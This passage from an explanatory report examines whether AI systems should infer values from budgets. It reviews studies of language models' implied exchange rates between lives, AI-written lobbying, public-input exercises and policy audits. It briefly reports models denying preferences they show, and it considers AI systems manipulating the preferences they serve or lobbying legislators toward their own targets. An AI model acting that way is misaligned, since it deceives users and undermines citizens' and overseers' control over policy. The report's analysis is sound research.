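Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) also measured the trade-offs between people that existing language models make. In *Utility Engineering*, they gave 23 models many pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, then looked for scores that best explained the answers. Larger models answered more consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the town that voted on three school budgets.

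To compare lives, they varied the number of people, N, and the country. They fitted a curve for each country:

score = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate between lives in two countries is the ratio at which they get equal scores. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o valued one Japanese life roughly as much as ten American lives. It also valued American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

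The logarithm makes these ratios sensitive to small differences in the scores. If a is the same for both countries, the ratio is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. Halving d would reduce a ratio of 10 to about 3.2.

The ratios also depend on how the question is worded. Each option described only the people who were saved, so a model could treat the choice as one between two pieces of good news. When a critic reran the test with options that also stated who would die, GPT-4o's ratio fell from about 6 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. Mazeika has since reported that letting models reason before they answer also brings the ratios much closer to one. Mazeika and colleagues mainly measured stated preferences rather than revealed ones, since they asked the models what they preferred and the models gave up nothing by choosing either option.

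In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues repeated the test on five other models, which could reason briefly before answering. They put the same choices into different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but the exchange rates changed a lot. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. Rankings of lives saved in different regions were among the least stable.

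A model may change its answers to fit its prediction of what a Reddit reader expects, which Trhlik and colleagues did not test. But their result makes it hard to describe the value a model places on an American life without saying what the model was doing. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raised a similar doubt about surveys that measure which culture's values a model shares. They tested whether the results reflect the model or the survey's design, and found significant limitations in the survey methods.

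Unequal treatment also appears in more practical tasks. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models rationing medical care treated identical cases differently depending on the patient's nationality or religion. But differences between countries are not always bias. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) compared the sums that models proposed as compensation for a one-hour delay in different countries. Lower sums in poorer countries could reflect local wages, just as a low welfare weight on money can be compatible with equal concern for well-being.

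None of these trade-offs is known to come from budgets. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that they come from training text, because larger models have more similar preferences and their training texts overlap. Nobody has traced an exchange rate to particular documents. Government spending would be a surprising source for GPT-4o's ratios, because the US government spends far more on Americans than on Pakistanis, while GPT-4o ranked Pakistanis above Americans.

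*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing the link with budgets. It asked GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok to divide social spending in Spain and Germany. The models showed a similar bias in both countries. The study attributes this to their training data, which it says leads them to mirror public debate, where housing and youth unemployment get far more attention than pensions and routine health care. If that is right, these models learned about social priorities from what people argue about, which can be very different from what their governments pay for.

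## Should an AI system act on values inferred from budgets?

Suppose researchers solved these problems, and an AI system could work out from a country's budgets exactly how much its citizens value one another, foreigners and future generations. We would still have to decide how the system should use that knowledge. It could treat a budget as evidence about values, as a commitment to respect, or as the source of a target to pursue. The table shows what each approach would mean for a system that helps run an aid agency, after the legislature has appropriated $10 million for clinics in Ethiopia.

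| Use of the budget | What the system does | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tells officials what the spending suggests about the country's priorities, along with rival explanations | The inference is accurate enough to be informative |
| Commitment | Spends the $10 million on clinics in Ethiopia and on nothing else | The legislature had the authority to decide |
| Target | Calculates a welfare weight for Ethiopians and applies it to all its decisions | The inference is accurate, and the weight is one the system ought to act on |

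A justification for using spending data in one way may not support using it in another. Someone's shopping receipts can be excellent evidence that they smoke, but they don't give an assistant a reason to order more cigarettes. If an appropriation for foreign aid passed only because its supporters traded votes with legislators from farm districts, it is poor evidence of what most citizens value, but it still binds the aid agency.

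Proposals for law-following AI rely on the legislature's authority, so they support treating a budget as a commitment. That authority doesn't extend to treating it as a target, because legislators vote for an amount of money, not a welfare weight. On Kopczuk and colleagues' figures, the United States gave an Ethiopian's well-being one two-thousandth of the weight of an American's, assuming all its aid arrived. A system that adopted this weight, which Congress has never voted for, would protect one American from an illness rather than protect 1,999 Ethiopians from it.

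OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public document on how its models should behave. It says that even the company's mission of benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Instead, OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions according to a set order of authority. If the models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging morality for everyone.

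Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make a general case against using preferences as a target. People construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is only information about those things. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories on request, but that doesn't show that they think the copying is right. A system that pursued everyone's combined preferences would also be a kind of central planner. It would need an unrealistic amount of information and would give immense power to whoever built it.

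Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people concerned negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays. On this view, a system that manages food aid needs rules such as not diverting shipments and reporting losses honestly, rather than a social welfare function for the world.

### Accurate inference, unjust values

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gives three reasons why revealed preferences lack authority over what an AI system should do. People sometimes choose things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some want others to suffer. People who have had little for a long time may come to expect little, so their choices understate what they deserve. Gabriel is mainly discussing individuals, but budgets can have all three faults.

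School budgets in the segregated American South of the 1920s and 1930s served the dominant group. They favoured white children when most Black adults could not vote. Suppose an AI system inferred values from the budget of a state that had equal numbers of white and Black children and spent $30 on each white child and $10 on each Black child. If money was equally useful in both kinds of school, the logarithmic formula from the clinic example would give white children three times the weight of Black children. A system that acted on those weights would split a new $1 million library fund into $750,000 for white schools and $250,000 for Black ones.

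This inference could be accurate about the people who voted. A better model of politics might correct for the exclusion of Black voters by counting every adult equally. But if most adults in the state were white and wanted unequal schools, the majority's favourite budget would still discriminate. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that segregated public schools violated the constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which applied whatever most voters wanted.

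Gabriel argues that developers may need to limit what AI does even when a society widely supports a practice. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to "the morality of the present moment", because people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be making similar mistakes.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, take the objection further. They agree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that AI should not simply match preferences, but they doubt that negotiation is the solution, because a fair negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. They want a non-negotiable minimum standard, which is that AI should aim at competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that minimum, they would let societies make different trade-offs.

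This floor probably would not have protected Black schoolchildren, since the courts of the time largely tolerated unequal school spending. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness also don't settle how much foreigners should count, which is the question an aid budget raises.

### People who have no vote

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, call an approach democratic if the people an AI system affects get to decide its rules. A donor country's aid budget fails this test because the recipients have no say in it. Children and future generations also have no say in the schools, debts and climate that a budget leaves them.

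One way to take such people into account is to use the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil might want AI to help the worst-off most. In a strong version of this idea, AI would count as aligned only if it benefited the world's worst-off people. A weight of one two-thousandth for Ethiopians would be very hard to defend to someone behind the veil, who might turn out to be Ethiopian.

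Present voters may care about their grandchildren, but Gabriel notes that they probably care less about more distant generations. Even the patient citizen from the discounting example, with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, gives well-being 50 years from now only half a percent of the weight of well-being today. Gabriel therefore thinks it is better to protect future people on the grounds that they matter in themselves.

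Outsiders can have a voice without a full vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest listening most to the people a harm would hurt most, who also tend to know most about it, and sometimes giving them a veto. Villagers in Ethiopia could then reject an aid project that would flood their land, but would have no control over the donor country's taxes.

Such rights need institutions to enforce them. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the example of predictive policing, where systems learn from biased arrest records and the communities that suffer most are least able to correct them. A system can openly do exactly what one group wants while harming another. LaCroix concludes that alignment depends on continuing governance, including ways for the people affected to contest decisions. If a system learned from another country's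 budget to give aid recipients' interests little weight, they would have even less recourse than those communities.

### The case for elected bodies

If AI systems don't infer values from budgets, someone still has to choose their values, and at present AI companies mostly do. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects to this in the case of the constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide its model Claude, which places Anthropic above the businesses and people who use the model. The article argues that questions such as whether AI should identify bombing targets should be settled by legislatures, treaties and the public, not by one chief executive's conscience. Kolt and colleagues similarly warn that the public will remain unable to scrutinize choices about alignment unless those choices are made as openly as laws are.

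Steingrüber and Baum explain why this reply is appealing. If we knew which values were correct, a developer could justify using them on that basis. Reasonable people disagree too much for that, so democratic approaches offer a political justification instead of a theoretical one. Elected bodies can also correct themselves. If one Congress gives too little aid, the next can give more.

This is a strong argument for letting legislatures make rules for AI, but a much weaker one for inferring values from budgets, because a developer has to make many choices to infer any values from a budget. One is the formula for well-being, which made an enormous difference to India's weight. The developer would also have to decide how far to correct for lobbying and for people who didn't vote. The company would still make these decisions, and they would be harder for the public to find than the text of a published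 constitution. A legislature that wants AI systems to give foreigners a certain weight can debate that weight and vote on it.

Another defence of democratic choice is that large groups judge well. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if 1,001 people independently judge a yes-or-no question and each has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9 percent of the time. If each has only a 45 percent chance, the majority will almost always be wrong. Steingrüber and Baum point out that voters rarely judge independently, and that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that made democracy attractive. This defence works poorly for foreign aid because so many Americans make the same mistake about how much the government spends on it.

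How easily a system's mistakes can be corrected also depends on how it uses the budget. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that the preference data used to train language models stays fixed after developers collect it. A system that learned its values from the budgets of the 2010s would keep those values after an election unless its developer retrained it. A system that treats the budget as a commitment can look up the current law and follow a new one from the day it takes effect.

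*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes aligning institutions and AI systems together. A system that does exactly what an organisation intends can still cause harm if the organisation's goals conflict with what other people value. The paper also calls for models of value that can distinguish lasting values from passing preferences. For a budget, this might mean recording why legislators supported an item as well as how much they spent on it.

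### When AI influences what it learns from

If AI systems infer a society's values from its policies, influencing policy becomes more profitable. Suppose an industry can win a $10 million subsidy, and hospitals, charities and cities use AI systems to manage another $200 million. If these systems treat the subsidy as a sign of public support and move 5 percent of that money to the industry, winning the subsidy brings in $20 million in total, so the industry would be willing to pay up to twice as much to get it.

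The distortion can also grow from year to year. Say residents want their town to spend 50 percent of its budget on clinics, and a lobby manages to add 2 percentage points each year. An AI system assumes that last year's share is what residents want and recommends the same again. The council gives this recommendation a weight of *a* and what residents actually want a weight of 1 − *a*:

this year's share = (a × last year's share) + ((1 − a) × 50) + 2

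The share eventually settles at 50 + 2 / (1 − a), as the table shows.

| Weight on the AI system's recommendation (a) | Share for clinics in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 70% |

The lobby is no stronger in the last row than in the first. But each year's budget seems to confirm the system's estimate, because the system helped to produce that budget. Following the system also makes it harder for residents to change course. If they come to want 40 percent, a council that ignores the system will go from 52 to 42 percent in the first year, while one with an *a* of 0.8 will go only from 60 to 58 percent.

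AI systems can also do the lobbying. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies, based on summaries of the bills and descriptions of the companies. The model was right in 75.1 percent of 485 cases, compared with 70.9 percent for always answering "no" and 52.2 percent for the previous version of the model.

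When the model classified a bill as relevant to a company, it wrote a letter to the bill's sponsor on the company's behalf. Its first letter for a drug company supported a bill to make Medicare negotiate drug prices, which the company's own lobbyist would probably not have supported. Nay then prompted the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to give broader reasons for them. The new letter proposed that Medicare consider research and marketing costs when it negotiated.

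Nay thinks AI lobbying threatens the plan to learn society's values from law, because AI that influences the law could corrupt that source. This could happen even if no AI system has goals of its own, because many uncoordinated lobbying letters could gradually move policy away from what citizens want. Nay would let AI learn from the law but "stop short of AI making law", and asks whether lobbying disclosure rules should change. Cheaper lobbying could also help charities and individual citizens, though Nay thinks campaign donations probably have more influence than any letter.

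Models have since become far better at the legal reading that this work requires, as their law exam grades show. AI companies also take political manipulation seriously. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on public input to the Model Spec, lists large-scale targeted political persuasion among the concerns behind the company's current rules. These developments make Nay's scenario more plausible, but they do not show how much AI lobbying has changed any budget.

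A system with a target based on future budgets would have its own reason to lobby, since it could persuade legislators to pass budgets that make the target easier to reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the same danger for personal assistants, which might manipulate the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. A system that uses budgets only as evidence has less to gain from changing them, although the people who read its reports may still want to influence its conclusions.

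### Asking people directly

Budgets are cheap to collect and involve real money, but they answer only the questions that legislators happened to face. Researchers can ask people directly about other questions, and can include people who have no vote. The main methods have different weaknesses:

| Method | Cost | Who takes part | Trade-offs | How someone could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
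| Survey with an explicit budget | Low | A sample, which can be representative | Clear, but with imaginary money | Choose the wording and the options |
| Participatory budgeting | Moderate | Residents who choose to come | Real money, but only for local projects | Bring many supporters to the vote |
| Citizens' assembly | High for each person | A small group, usually chosen by lottery | Discussed in depth, but often without fixed sums | Choose the experts and the agenda |
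| AI developer's public-input exercise | Low to moderate | People the developer recruits | Usually between rules or answers, not uses of money | Choose the examples and which results to adopt |

The British tax-summary experiment is a good example of a survey with an explicit budget. Researchers could run a similar survey in a country that receives aid and ask people whether they would prefer clinics, roads or cash.

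In participatory budgeting, which Porto Alegre, Brazil, began in 1989, residents propose and choose projects for part of a public budget. They live with the results, so they have reason to choose carefully. Some cities also let teenagers and non-citizens vote. But people with free time or an organised group behind them are more likely to take part, and a city's list of projects rarely includes help for people abroad. An AI system could learn from the votes how residents rank a playground against a bus shelter, but not how much they value people abroad.

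Citizens' assemblies give a small group time to learn about a subject. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes one in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends in 2026 to discuss how the county government should use AI. They spent about 25 hours each and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. A poll of 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 points, compared with 3 points for a poll of 1,000. An assembly is therefore better for learning what people conclude after discussion than for measuring what the public thinks now.

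In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the whole world and be independent of AI companies and national governments. People in poor countries would then help make decisions that rich countries now make. They might still have little power over a donor's budget, because the donor's legislature could ignore the assembly's advice.

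### What AI developers have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) says the company sought a sample roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform for public deliberation, to vote on proposed rules or add their own. Anthropic combined the results into a public constitution, which shared about half its values with the constitution the company had written for Claude.

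*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on its standard one. So the public's rules changed a model, but only an experimental one. Caputo wrote in 2026 that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had fully incorporated the results of its democratic exercises into its models.

For a 2025 exercise, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about how a model should behave, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience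 and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the document itself matches public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Participants also judged answers one prompt at a time, without weighing one principle against another.

Researchers and an automated process turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with participants. The immediate result was a revised Model Spec, and OpenAI says that training can lag behind changes to it. The public's role is advisory, since a range of OpenAI staff approve the final wording.

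In late 2025 Anthropic ran a much larger exercise on a different subject, surveying nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Forty-eight percent put curing diseases among their top three hopes, and 64 percent feared job losses (Anthropic, 2026). The company presents the survey as a way to understand public opinion, and the answers do not translate directly into rules for a model.

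None of these exercises had people divide money between groups, so they could not replace the welfare weights an analyst might calculate from a budget. They do show that developers can ask the public about values directly, though giving the public control over the result is harder.

### Showing people what a policy implies

Björkegren and colleagues propose a more modest use for inferred values. An analyst calculates the values a policy implies and shows them to officials and citizens, who can then revise the policy. They aim to move the debate from means, such as who should receive a payment, to ends, such as how much health matters compared with income. People may agree about who would benefit most from a programme and still disagree about whose benefit should count for more.

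The calculation can also run from values to policy. For PROGRESA, the researchers asked how officials should have ranked households if they had cared about only one result. Officials who cared only about consumption should have favoured indigenous households, while those who cared only about school attendance should have put richer households first. Seeing that ranking might change the mind of someone who says an anti-poverty programme should be all about education.

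An audit needs estimates of who benefits from a policy, which a pilot programme with random selection can supply. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method could also apply to university admissions and grants for small businesses.

The identification problem is easier to handle when an AI system audits a budget than when it pursues the values inferred from one. To pursue them, the system has to choose one explanation of the budget, whereas an auditor can present several and ask officials which is right. For example, the auditor could tell legislators that their aid budget implies a weight of 0.01 on a recipient's well-being if they expect all the aid to arrive, and 0.1 if they expect only a tenth of it to arrive. Legislators who believed most aid arrives, and thought 0.01 far too low, would have a reason to give more. Those who believed most of it disappears could ask for evidence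 before the next vote. Others might reply that they were relying on other donors, which the auditor could then include in the calculation.

The auditor still has some power, because the result depends on which outcomes and formulas the auditor includes. A farm lobby could pay for an audit that counts the income of wheat growers and leaves out the effect of food aid on farmers abroad. Publishing the assumptions and letting rival groups run their own audits would make such choices easier to spot. People without a vote, such as aid recipients, could also take part by saying whether the audit had counted the benefits that matter to them.

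An audit also can't make officials care about its results. Many southern legislators of the 1930s would have seen nothing wrong with a budget that gave a white child three times the weight of a Black child. But a published figure would have given Black parents a specific disparity to challenge in court.
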